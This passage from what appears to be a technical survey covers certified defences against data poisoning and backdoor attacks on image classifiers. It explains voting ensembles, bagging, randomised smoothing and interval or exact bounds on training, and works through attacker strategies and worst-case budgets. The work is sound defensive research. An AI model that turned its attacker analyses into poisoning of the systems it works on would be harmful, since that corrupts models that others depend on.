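DPA's formula assumes that every poisoned sample moves a vote from the winner to the strongest rival. Wang and colleagues designed Finite Aggregation so that the defender can often rule this out. They split the data into $kd$ small slices and put each slice in $d$ of $kd$ overlapping training sets, each of which still holds about $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned sample then reaches $d$ of the $kd$ models, the same share of the vote as in DPA.

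The advantage is that the defender knows which models share a slice. Let $M_j$ be the $d$ models that train on slice $j$. Poison in that slice can reduce the lead of $c$ over $c'$ by at most

$$p_j=\sum_{i\in M_j}\Big(2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,i\text{ votes for }c\,]+\mathbb{1}[\,i\text{ votes for a third class}\,]\Big).$$

A model that already votes for $c'$ adds nothing, because the attacker has no more to gain from it. To certify a budget of $r$, the defender sums the $r$ largest values of $p_j$. The prediction is safe if the total is no larger than the lead or, when $c'$ wins ties, no larger than the lead minus one. The defender repeats the check for every rival class.

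Suppose that DPA with eight models gives 4 votes for cat, 2 for dog and 2 for fox, and that cat loses ties. One poisoned sample can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which ties cat and dog at 3 votes each, so the radius is zero. Finite Aggregation with $d=2$ has 16 models. Suppose they vote in the same proportions, with 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 4 for fox. If each slice happens to feed one model that votes cat and one that does not, a single poisoned sample can at most turn one cat vote and one fox vote into dog votes. Cat still wins by 7 to 6, so the radius is one.

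For the same set of trained models, this bound is never weaker than DPA's. On CIFAR-10 with $k=50$ and $d=32$, it gave 38% of test images a larger radius, by 1.2 samples on average. The largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The method requires training $d$ times as many models, which means 1,600 instead of 50 in the CIFAR-10 example. The largest possible radius is still $k/2$, because when the vote is unanimous, every model trained on a given slice votes for the winner.

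*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves on ordinary majority voting without extra training. A neural network scores every class, but an ordinary vote uses only each model's highest-scoring class. In this method, the models first vote as usual, then vote again between the two leading classes, each choosing the one it scores higher.

In the earlier example, 34 of the 50 models vote for cat and 10 for dog. If the other six all vote for fox and cat wins ties, making dog win on the first-round votes alone takes 13 poisoned samples. In the second round, those six must vote for either cat or dog. If four of them vote for cat, the result is 38 to 12, and making dog win takes 14 poisoned samples.

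The attacker now has other routes, though. One is to eliminate cat in the first round by lifting both dog and fox above it, which would take 18 samples here. Another is to help fox overtake dog in the first round and then beat cat in the second, which can mean taking votes from the original runner-up. This takes at least 15 samples if the dog voters are evenly split between cat and fox. The certificate has to cover the route that needs the fewest samples, which is still the one described before these two, so the radius is 13, up from 12.

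A run-off can also reduce the certified radius. If all six fox voters had preferred dog, the second round would have ended 34 to 16, with a radius of only 9. Rezaei and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy without poison and slightly lower certified accuracy at small budgets. At larger budgets, the run-off raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with $k=50$ and budgets of 15 or more, it certified more images with 50 models than Finite Aggregation did with 1,600. With $k=250$, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d=16$.

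Rezaei and colleagues also used the extra computation in another way. They trained $d$ networks on each partition with different random seeds and averaged the networks' scores to produce one vote per partition. Combined with a run-off, this method reached a certified accuracy of 47.61% on CIFAR-10 with $k=50$, $d=32$ and a budget of 20, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation. Most of that difference must come from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.70 points to the averaged models on CIFAR-10.

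The figure deserves some caution. With 16 networks per partition instead of 32, the same method reached only 27.47%. Doubling the number of networks raised certified accuracy by less than half a point in the other settings where it was tried, and it is unclear why it should add 20 points here.

Better base models seem to help more than better vote counting. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without losing accuracy, just by changing how they augmented the base models' training images (for example with altered copies).

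### How many flips it takes to change one model

All the certificates described so far assume that a single poisoned sample can make a base model vote for any class. This is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of images, and it penalises defenders who use a few large partitions. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for label flips. For each base model and each class, it calculates how many labels in the model's partition an attacker would have to flip to make the model vote for that class. It then searches for the combination of changed votes that makes another class win with the fewest flips.

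Suppose 10 models vote 8 to 2 for cat over dog, and cat wins ties. DPA certifies the prediction against three label flips, because four changed votes would make dog the winner. If each of the eight cat models needs at least 20 flipped labels before it changes its vote, the attacker needs at least 80 flips, so the certified radius is 79.

The difficult part is finding the number of flips for each model, which is intractable for ordinary neural networks of useful size. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like a simpler kernel method, which compares a test image with every training image. With two classes, labels $y_i=\pm1$ and strong enough regularisation, the prediction becomes

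$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,Q(x,x_i)\Big),$$

where $Q(x,x_i)$ measures how similar the network considers the test image $x$ and the training image $x_i$. This is itself a weighted vote, with training labels as the voters. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the sign changes. Counting those flips gives the exact radius of the model.

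With a related regression model on CIFAR-10, 10 partitions certified a median of 219 flips and 1,000 partitions only 173. On MNIST, 12 partitions certified 356 flips and 1,200 partitions only 82. These results contradict the usual advice to use as many partitions as possible, at least for heavily regularised models. More partitions still helped when regularisation was weak.

The medians are still lower than the 392 and 645 flips that Levine and Feizi certified in 2020. The comparison is rough because the base models differ. It also favours the newer method, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median only over images that the model classifies correctly.

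In their results without partitions, a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions can't certify any prediction beyond 500. On several datasets, the single model had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. The $k/2$ ceiling therefore comes from treating each model as a black box that one sample can overturn, and a defender who can analyse the model itself may exceed it.

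So far this works only under narrow conditions. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones, with an error that shrinks as the width grows. Like SS-DPA, the method relies on features extracted from trusted images, and the regularisation that makes it tractable can reduce accuracy. Its main limitation is that it does not cover inserted or altered images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still consider votes over partitions the state of the art against those attacks.

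## Votes over random subsets and noisy copies of the data

A vote over fixed partitions lets each poisoned sample reach only one base model. In other voting defences, the defender trains many models, each on a random subset of the data, a noisy copy of it, or a noisy subset. A small amount of poison then misses most of the models, or the noise masks its effect.

### Bagging as a certificate

Bagging, which dates from the 1990s, combines models that each learn from a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned it into a certified defence. To train each base model, the defender draws $k$ examples at random, with replacement, from the $n$ in the training set. The ensemble predicts the class that a model trained this way is most likely to choose.

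Suppose an attacker alters $r$ of the $n$ samples. A single draw misses all of them with probability $1-r/n$, so a subset of $k$ draws contains no poison with probability $(1-r/n)^k$. Now imagine drawing the same positions from the clean and the poisoned dataset. Unless a draw hits an altered sample, the two subsets are identical and give the same vote. Poisoning can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote by at most

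$$t = 1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^k$$

and raise a rival's share by at most $t$. If the winner leads by more than $2t$, the prediction cannot change.

If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 MNIST digits and each subset contains 100 images, a subset avoids the poison with probability 0.846, so $t$ is 0.154 and the required gap is about 0.31. An image that gets 70% of the vote for "7" and 20% for "1" has a certificate at this budget because its gap is 0.50, but an image that gets 60% and 35% has no certificate because its gap is only 0.25.

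For altered samples, Jia and colleagues' theorem gives exactly this condition. It is less demanding if the attacker can only insert samples or only remove them:

| Attack on 60,000 samples, with $k=100$ | Required gap | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alter 100 | $2\left(1-(1-r/n)^k\right)$ | 0.31 |
| Insert 100 | $(1+r/n)^k-1$ | 0.18 |
| Remove 100 | $1-(1-r/n)^k$ | 0.15 |

Removal does the least damage because it creates no new subsets, so the ensemble only loses the votes of models that would have seen the removed samples. An attacker who can mix removal, insertion and alteration is no stronger than one who alters samples, since an alteration is a removal plus an insertion. Jia and colleagues count an alteration as one change, so 100 altered samples here correspond to a symmetric difference of 200.

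They also proved that no defender can certify more from the vote shares alone. For any larger attack, some learning algorithm would produce the same vote shares on clean data, but the winning class would lose or tie after poisoning. A better certificate therefore requires some knowledge of how the base models learn.

With $k=100$ and 1,000 models, bagging reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST with up to 100 training images altered, inserted or removed. Larger subsets make the base models more accurate but are more likely to contain poison. With $k=100$, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction against more than 414 altered images, or 0.69% of the data.

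In a comparison on MNIST 1s and 7s, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% at 50 poisoned images, while earlier methods had 0%. The comparison put methods that add noise to pixels and labels at a disadvantage, because they certify against a number of changed values. Jia and colleagues converted that number to images by dividing it by 785 (784 pixels and a label).

### How many models a certificate takes

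There are about $10^{478}$ ways to draw 100 samples from 60,000, so nobody can compute the exact vote shares. The defender instead trains models on a random selection of these draws, counts their votes and works out a range for each class that contains its true share with high probability. The certificate uses the bottom of the winner's range and the top of the runner-up's. If the ranges overlap, the method abstains.

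Jia and colleagues allowed a probability of 0.001 that at least one certificate in the test set was wrong. Dividing this among 10,000 test images and ten classes allows each bound a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. At that level, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models guarantees only that the true vote share is at least 98.2%, which lowers the largest possible radius from 414 to 393.

The effect is larger for close votes. If a single rival takes all the other votes, the winner needs a true share of about 65% for a gap of 0.31. To prove a share that large, it needs about 74% of the votes from 1,000 models, or 68% from 10,000. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

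### Random label flips

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds noise to a model's input many times and takes the most common prediction. Researchers first used it to protect trained models against small changes to a test input. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, added the noise to the training labels instead. With two classes, the defender flips each label with probability $q$ before training, and the prediction is the class that most models trained this way would choose. The random flips partly mask any flips the attacker made.

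If the winning class has a vote share of $p$, the prediction is safe against $r$ malicious flips when

$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

This condition is hard to meet. With $q=0.1$, a 99% vote share does not certify even one flip, and certifying ten requires a share within about $10^{-16}$ of unanimity, which no realistic number of sampled models could prove. With $q=0.4$, a 99% share certifies 19 flips, but a model learns very little from such noisy labels unless the task is easy. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same share.

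Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a simple classifier, least-squares regression on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Because each label flips independently, the Chernoff bound limits how often the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The defender can therefore compute a bound on $p$ from a formula, without training an ensemble or needing a confidence level.

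On the Dogfish photographs, an attacker who could target each test image separately needed at most 23 label flips to change over 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. On MNIST 1s and 7s, smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%. Levine and Feizi later surpassed this defence on CIFAR-10 with a partition vote.

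As with SS-DPA, the certificate covers only changed labels, and it fails if the attacker can poison the data behind the features.

### Gaussian noise on the inputs

A backdoor attacker changes the content of training samples as well as their labels. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) smoothed the inputs instead. The researchers made many copies of the training set, added fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every image in each copy, and trained one model per copy. Models trained only on noisy images did poorly on clean ones, so *RAB* also added a fixed noise pattern to each model's test inputs.

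Let $\delta_i$ be the pattern that the attacker added to training image $i$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the top two classes. The prediction is safe if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The budget here is the total size of all the changes. With $\sigma=0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.64. Patterns of size 0.1 then use it up after 41 images. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, which already exceeds the limit.

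A certificate guarantees that an image with a trigger gets the same prediction it would have got if the training images had contained no trigger. Labels the attacker changed stay wrong in both cases, so the guarantee does not cover their effect. Weber and colleagues say that label flipping can still break the system.

Weber and colleagues tested patterns of size 0.1 on images that had fooled an undefended model. Certified accuracy on these images was about 24% for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models each, and between 9% and 16% for ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, with 200 models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than four percentage points. However, they fine-tuned pretrained models on only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images (60 and 50 images, respectively), and the attacker could not alter the pretraining.

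For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, the effect of the noise can be computed exactly, without training an ensemble. This method worked badly on images but gave a certified accuracy of 33% to 42% on backdoored emails from a spam dataset.

Noise also makes images harder to learn from. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) cleans the training data with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. Its certificate covers attackers who make small changes to images and leave the labels correct. The defender must also trust the diffusion model.

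### Noise on random subsets

Noise added to the whole dataset has to mask all the poison, but if the defender draws a small subset first, the noise has to mask only the few poisoned samples in that subset. *BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines bagging with random flips. It draws a subset, then randomly changes some of the feature values and, if the attacker can alter labels, some of the labels. To cover backdoors, it also randomly changes some feature values of the test input.

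The attacker may change up to $s$ values in each of $r$ training samples. To find the certified radius, Zhang and colleagues group the possible noisy subsets by how many altered samples they contain and how much more likely their noisy values are under the clean data than under the poisoned data. They then calculate the worst vote that any learning algorithm could produce on the poisoned data, given its vote on the clean data.

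The table compares certified accuracy on MNIST with the same subset size of 100. BagFlip keeps each pixel value with probability 0.8.

| Attack on each poisoned image | Share of images poisoned | Bagging | BagFlip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| One pixel | 0.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| One pixel | 1% | 0% | 46.2% |
| One pixel | 2% | 0% | 24.2% |
| Any number of pixels | 0.27% | 85.5% | 74.5% |
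| Any number of pixels | 0.53% | 61.5% | 39.2% |

Bagging treats an image with one changed pixel as completely compromised, so its certificates cover poisoning of at most 0.66% of the data, close to the ceiling calculated above. BagFlip can certify against a larger poisoned share when the changes to each image are small. Once the attacker may change eight pixels per image, BagFlip's certificates are nearly as weak as they are for unlimited changes, and plain bagging gives stronger ones.

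BagFlip also did much better than RAB against one-pixel backdoors. With 1.5% of the training images poisoned, its certified accuracy in telling MNIST 0s from 1s was 96.5%, while RAB's was zero. But BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on the malware dataset EMBER.

### One proof for many kinds of attack

Each of these methods needed its own proof, and a new kind of noise or attacker would have required another. Rose and Oprea give a general procedure. Their poisoning budget has four parts:

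- $m_p$, the number of training samples the attacker alters;
- $\varepsilon_f$, how far the features of each altered sample may move;
- $\varepsilon_l$, how far its label may move;
- $\varepsilon_{te}$, how far the test input may move, for example when the attacker adds a trigger.

Setting $\varepsilon_f$ to zero and leaving labels free gives a label-flipping attacker. Leaving both features and labels free, with no change to the test input, gives the attacker that bagging covers when the attacker alters samples but does not add or remove them. A prediction no longer has one certified radius, because a certificate that tolerates more poisoned samples may tolerate only smaller changes to each.

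The proof uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Each is the average of a convex function $f$ of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. Training a model and asking it for a prediction cannot increase an f-divergence, so if the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data are at most $\tau$ apart, so are the votes they produce. The defender finds the vote shares within that distance that are worst for the winner. If the winner still leads, the prediction is safe. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) developed this test for noise on a model's inputs in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*.

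The hard part is finding $\tau$, since the noisy data could come from any of the $n^k$ subsets. Rose and Oprea group the subsets by $s$, the number of altered samples they contain. With Gaussian noise on the features and no trigger,

$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr(s)\;\delta\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_f\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Pr(s)$ is the probability of drawing $s$ altered samples, and $\delta$ is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are the given distance apart. Changing how the defender draws subsets affects only $\Pr(s)$, and changing the kind of noise affects only $\delta$, so sampling methods and kinds of noise can be combined without a new proof.

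The simplest divergence to use is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to the same event. In that case $\delta(d)=2\Phi(d/2)-1$, and the winner must lead by more than $2\tau$. For the earlier example of 100 altered images out of 60,000 and subsets of 100, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ changes the required gap as follows:

| Largest change to each altered image, $\varepsilon_f$ | Required gap |
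| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| unlimited (plain bagging) | 0.31 |

Rose and Oprea saw the same pattern in their MNIST experiments, which used the same subset size and noise. Their certificates were much larger than bagging's when each image could change by at most 1, but nearly the same when it could change by 2. Rose and Oprea used a family of divergences, which can give a stronger certificate than total variation alone.

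A trigger is harder to defend against because every model receives the altered test input, including models whose subsets contain no poison. In the formula, $\varepsilon_f\sqrt{s}$ becomes $\sqrt{\varepsilon_f^2 s+\varepsilon_{te}^2}$, so even the subsets with $s=0$ add to $\tau$. Rose and Oprea used more noise in their backdoor experiments, with $\sigma$ of 0.75 or 1 on MNIST. Their certified accuracy at telling 1s from 7s stayed over 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, while RAB certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. At 2%, a subset of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, whereas RAB trains on the full dataset and needs enough noise to mask all 260.

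Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks. On MNIST 1s and 7s, the certificates covered poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training data. Flipping a label makes it wrong, whereas an image with some noise added still shows what it depicts. Plain bagging was always more accurate when the training data was not poisoned. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well how to balance smaller subsets against stronger noise.

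The framework does not cover insertions or removals, so it is a poor fit for a model that learns from a stream, where an attacker mostly adds new samples. The certificate is still useful for showing that the prediction would have been the same if the attacker had sent honest data instead, but it does not cover the case where the attacker sent nothing.

The limit on feature changes is also hard to justify in this setting. It makes sense if someone tampers slightly with existing images, but a user who writes a new email has no original to stay close to. The operator would have to leave $\varepsilon_f$ unlimited, and the feature noise would no longer help. Plain bagging would be the better choice, and its proof covers insertions.

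### Redrawing the subsets when data arrives

Bagging has an advantage for a growing dataset because its condition depends on $r/n$, the share of the data the attacker controls. If an attacker supplies one sample in every 600, the required gap with $k=100$ stays at about 0.31 however long the attack lasts. A partition vote with a fixed number of partitions can certify against only a limited number of poisoned samples, and an attacker who keeps adding them will eventually exceed that limit.

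But each new sample changes the pool the defender draws from. After 1,000 new images are added to the 60,000, the old subsets are no longer random draws from the full dataset, so the old vote counts can't support a certificate. The simplest remedy is to redraw every subset and retrain every model. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one GPU to train 1,000 small networks on MNIST.

The operator could reduce retraining by giving each position in an old subset a small chance of switching to a new sample. When $m$ samples join the existing $n$, that chance is $m/(n+m)$, and the resulting subset has the same distribution as a fresh draw. With subsets of 100, adding 100 images to MNIST would require retraining about 15% of the models, and adding 1,000 would require retraining about 81%. A hash-based vote over 600 partitions of 100 images would retrain nearly the same shares.

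This shortcut is safe only if the new data does not depend on which subsets the operator drew earlier. An attacker who has studied the deployed model's answers may have learned something about those subsets and can use it to choose new samples. The confidence calculation is then invalid, and the operator has to draw new subsets.

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the random draws with a hash function, which limits how many subsets any one poisoned sample can enter. They also calculated how many predictions a single attack could change, instead of certifying each prediction separately.

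When the data changes, an operator using a method that adds noise to the full dataset has to retrain every model, because each one trains on every sample. Least-squares label smoothing is the exception, since the operator only has to solve one regression again.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even if no new data arrives, probabilistic methods must retrain thousands of models once they have made the number of predictions their error allowance covers. Deterministic methods can keep their models. An operator using a probabilistic method can postpone retraining by planning for more predictions. With 1,000 unanimous votes, planning for ten million inputs instead of 10,000 lowers the provable vote share only from 98.2% to 97.5%. This calculation assumes that users choose their inputs without knowing how this particular set of models behaves. On a live service, an attacker can keep submitting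 inputs until the sampled models give a misleading estimate of the true vote on one of them.

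## Bounds on the weights, carried through every training step

A voting defence replaces one model with hundreds or thousands. An operator who wants to keep a single model can instead calculate bounds on how far the poison could have moved each weight. If every set of weights within those bounds gives the same prediction, that prediction is certified. The calculation follows training one gradient step at a time, which is also how a model learns from a stream. However, the bounds tend to widen with every step.

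### An interval around each weight

The method in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* is called Abstract Gradient Training. Alongside ordinary training, the defender keeps a lower limit $w_L$ and an upper limit $w_U$ for every weight. Both start at the weight's initial value, which the attacker cannot influence. For each batch of $b$ samples, the defender then does the following:

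1. For each sample, find the smallest and largest gradient it could produce if the weights lay anywhere inside their current intervals. To do this, the defender passes intervals instead of single numbers forward through the network and back again.
2. Add the worst effect that $n$ poisoned samples in this batch could have on the average gradient.
3. Take the gradient step with both extremes, which gives the new interval.

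An arbitrary poisoned sample could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the defender has to clip each component of every gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. This is the only change to normal training. For one weight, let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the limits on the clipped gradient of sample $i$. If the attacker can replace up to $n$ samples in the batch, the average gradient lies between

$$g_L=\frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{\text{smallest } b-n} l_i-n\kappa\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad g_U=\frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{\text{largest } b-n} u_i+n\kappa\Big).$$

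At worst, the attacker removes the $n$ samples that pull hardest one way and inserts $n$ that pull the other way as hard as clipping allows. With learning rate $\alpha$, the new interval is

$$[\,w_L-\alpha g_U,\;\; w_U-\alpha g_L\,].$$

An attacker who can only shift existing features and labels by a limited amount has a limited effect even without clipping. In that case the defender adds up all $b$ upper limits, plus the $n$ largest increases poisoning could cause.

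The true weights start inside their intervals, and they stay inside because each training step computes new intervals that account for every weight in the old ones and every permitted batch. To check a prediction, the defender runs the test input through the network with intervals as weights. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The defender also replaces the input with an interval to cover a backdoor trigger.

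### Two steps by hand

In this example, a model with one weight predicts $wx$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. Every honest sample has $x=1$ and $y=1$, so its gradient is $w-1$. Training starts at $w=0$ with $\alpha=0.5$, $\kappa=1$ and batches of ten, and the attacker can replace one sample per batch.

In the first step, each honest gradient is $-1$. The average lies between $(-9-1)/10=-1$ and $(-9+1)/10=-0.8$, so the new interval runs from 0.4 to 0.5.

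In the second step, honest gradients lie between $-0.6$ and $-0.5$. The average lies between $(-5.4-1)/10=-0.64$ and $(-4.5+1)/10=-0.35$. The lower limit becomes $0.4+0.5\times0.35=0.575$ and the upper limit $0.5+0.5\times0.64=0.82$.

No attacker can actually reach either end. A weight of 0.4 has an honest gradient of $-0.6$, which pulls it up quickly, but the calculation paired it with the weaker gradient that belongs to a weight of 0.5. The weights an attacker can really reach run from 0.62 to 0.775. The error compounds over further steps:

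| Step | Calculated interval | Width | Width an attacker can really reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.575 to 0.82 | 0.245 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| 7 | −0.40 to 2.37 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| 10 | −1.90 to 3.87 | 5.77 | 0.22 |

Training keeps pulling the real weight back towards 1, so the reachable range levels off at about 0.22. The calculated interval does not account for this correction, and by step seven it is too wide to certify that the model's output for $x=1$ is positive.

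Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, show that this is a general property of interval arithmetic. When one interval is subtracted from another, their widths add:

$$\text{new width}=\text{old width}+\alpha\times\text{width of the gradient}.$$

The width therefore never shrinks. They also show that even on a convex loss, where ordinary training converges, the intervals can start to diverge once they contain the best weights.

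### Results on small networks

The experiments with Abstract Gradient Training used very large batches and few steps. The step counts in the table are estimates based on each dataset's size, the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

| Task | What was trained | Batch size | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household electricity use | a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | about 205 |
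| MNIST digits | a classifier on 32 features per image | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | the dense layers of a small image network | 6,000 | about 33 |
| Steering angles | the dense layers of the driving network PilotNet | 10,000 | about 6 |

This was partly necessary because, according to the paper, a useful guarantee often requires larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal.

On MNIST, with an attacker who could only flip labels, the method certified more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomised smoothing for a small number of flips. It never beat a partition vote among 3,000 models, although it needs only one model.

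The retinal-scan experiment is closer to a continual update. The researchers trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest disease, drusen. They then fine-tuned the dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and could be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. Beyond that point, an operator who cares only about the guarantee would do better to skip the update. If the attacker could instead change every pixel slightly (by up to 0.02), that point came at about 500 poisoned scans per batch.

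Backdoors were a much bigger problem. Even without poisoned training data, allowing a change of 0.009 to each pixel of the test scan reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

PilotNet predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The researchers fine-tuned it on a video with difficult lighting and let the attacker shift some of the recorded angles. Fine-tuning improved the predictions, but the guaranteed upper bound on the error rose with the number of poisoned samples, at a rate that depended strongly on how far the attacker could shift each angle.

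With the bounds, a training step took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as an ordinary one on three of the tasks, but nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans.

Simulated attacks on the electricity model moved its weights much less than the bounds allowed. The attacks were simple, so this doesn't show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks.

### Changes to training and test data together

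FullCert uses the same kind of intervals for a different attacker, who can change each feature of every training sample by at most $\varepsilon$ but cannot change the labels. The attacker can also change the test input. A certificate guarantees the right answer for every model that such poisoning could produce and every permitted version of the input.

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on Two-Moons, a toy dataset of points in two interleaved half-circles, and on MNIST 1s and 7s. When training started from random weights, certified accuracy reached 75% on Two-Moons with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 60% on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Guessing would get about 50% on both.

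If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, which is 39 times the MNIST budget. The certificate may be useful against measurement noise, but any edit to a stored image exceeds the budget.

Results were better when training began from a model already fitted to 100 clean samples. The closer that model was to its final accuracy, the higher the certified accuracy after training, because the intervals had fewer steps in which to widen.

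### Batch size, learning rate and clipping

Larger batches help when the number of poisoned samples per batch is fixed. In the one-weight example, one poisoned sample adds 0.01 to the width at each step in a batch of 100, and 0.1 in a batch of ten. But if an attacker supplies a fixed share of the stream, a larger batch contains proportionally more poisoned samples, and the only remaining benefit is that the same data takes fewer steps. FullCert assumes the attacker can alter every sample, and its results on Two-Moons barely changed with batch size. Certified accuracy stayed between 70.5% and 72.5% for batches of 50 to 1,000.

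A lower learning rate makes the intervals widen less at each step, but the model needs more steps to learn. In the one-weight example, each step multiplies the existing width by 1.45. Halving the learning rate lowers the factor to 1.225, but two such steps multiply the width by 1.50, slightly more than one step at the original rate. Lorenz and colleagues recommend small steps on theoretical grounds, yet FullCert did best on Two-Moons with a learning rate of 1.0, certifying 75% of test points compared with 71% at 0.01. The researchers attribute this difference to the smaller number of steps.

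Clipping keeps every gradient between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so the interval's width increases by at most $2\alpha\kappa$ per step. This is why the interval in the table widens by exactly 1 per step from step eight onwards. The formula implies that a smaller $\kappa$ should tighten the bounds and distort training more. The paper describes the opposite pattern on the retinal scans, with a larger $\kappa$ raising certified accuracy and lowering ordinary accuracy. This may be a wording error.

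Bigger networks generally had looser bounds. Depth is especially costly, because interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers.

### Solving each step exactly

The interval calculation goes wrong because it doesn't account for how a gradient depends on the weight it will change. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) tracks this dependence within each step. It writes the whole step as a set of equations and uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest and largest value each updated weight could take. The next step starts from those limits.

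In the one-weight example, this would give the true range at every step, and the width would never exceed 0.23. With many weights, the bounds are still somewhat loose, because separate limits for each weight include combinations that no attack could produce. But the intervals can now shrink, and Lorenz and colleagues did not see them diverge.

| Largest feature change on Two-Moons | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
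| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The methods certify about the same share of test points until the attacker is strong enough for the accumulated error to matter. FullCert's results at 0.01 also varied between random starting points, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with under 0.1 for MIBP-Cert.

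The solver also accepts unusual budgets, such as letting every missing survey answer take any valid value. When Lorenz and colleagues did this with a health survey of 714 older adults, the model's prediction was certain to stay the same for 95.8% of test cases.

This method requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at every step, and these can become much harder when the features are allowed to change more. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches of its search in the first two steps when features could change by 0.01, and 174,552 when they could change by 0.1.

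### Exact certificates for whole training runs

A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true. It is complete if it also certifies every prediction that is safe. The interval methods and MIBP-Cert are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate may mean either that an attack exists or that the bound was too loose.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, published the first method that is both sound and complete for ordinary gradient training. They put the attack, the entire training run and the test into one optimisation problem. A mixed-integer program is a problem in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The encoding has four parts:

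- Each training sample has a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the attacker changed it. These variables can add up to at most $n$.
- Every training step has its own copy of the weights, and equations for the gradient step link each copy to the next.
- Further 0-or-1 variables record which side of a kink each calculation falls on, for example whether a sample's hinge loss is zero.
- Each test input has a 0-or-1 variable for its predicted class, and the solver looks for the attack that causes the most errors.

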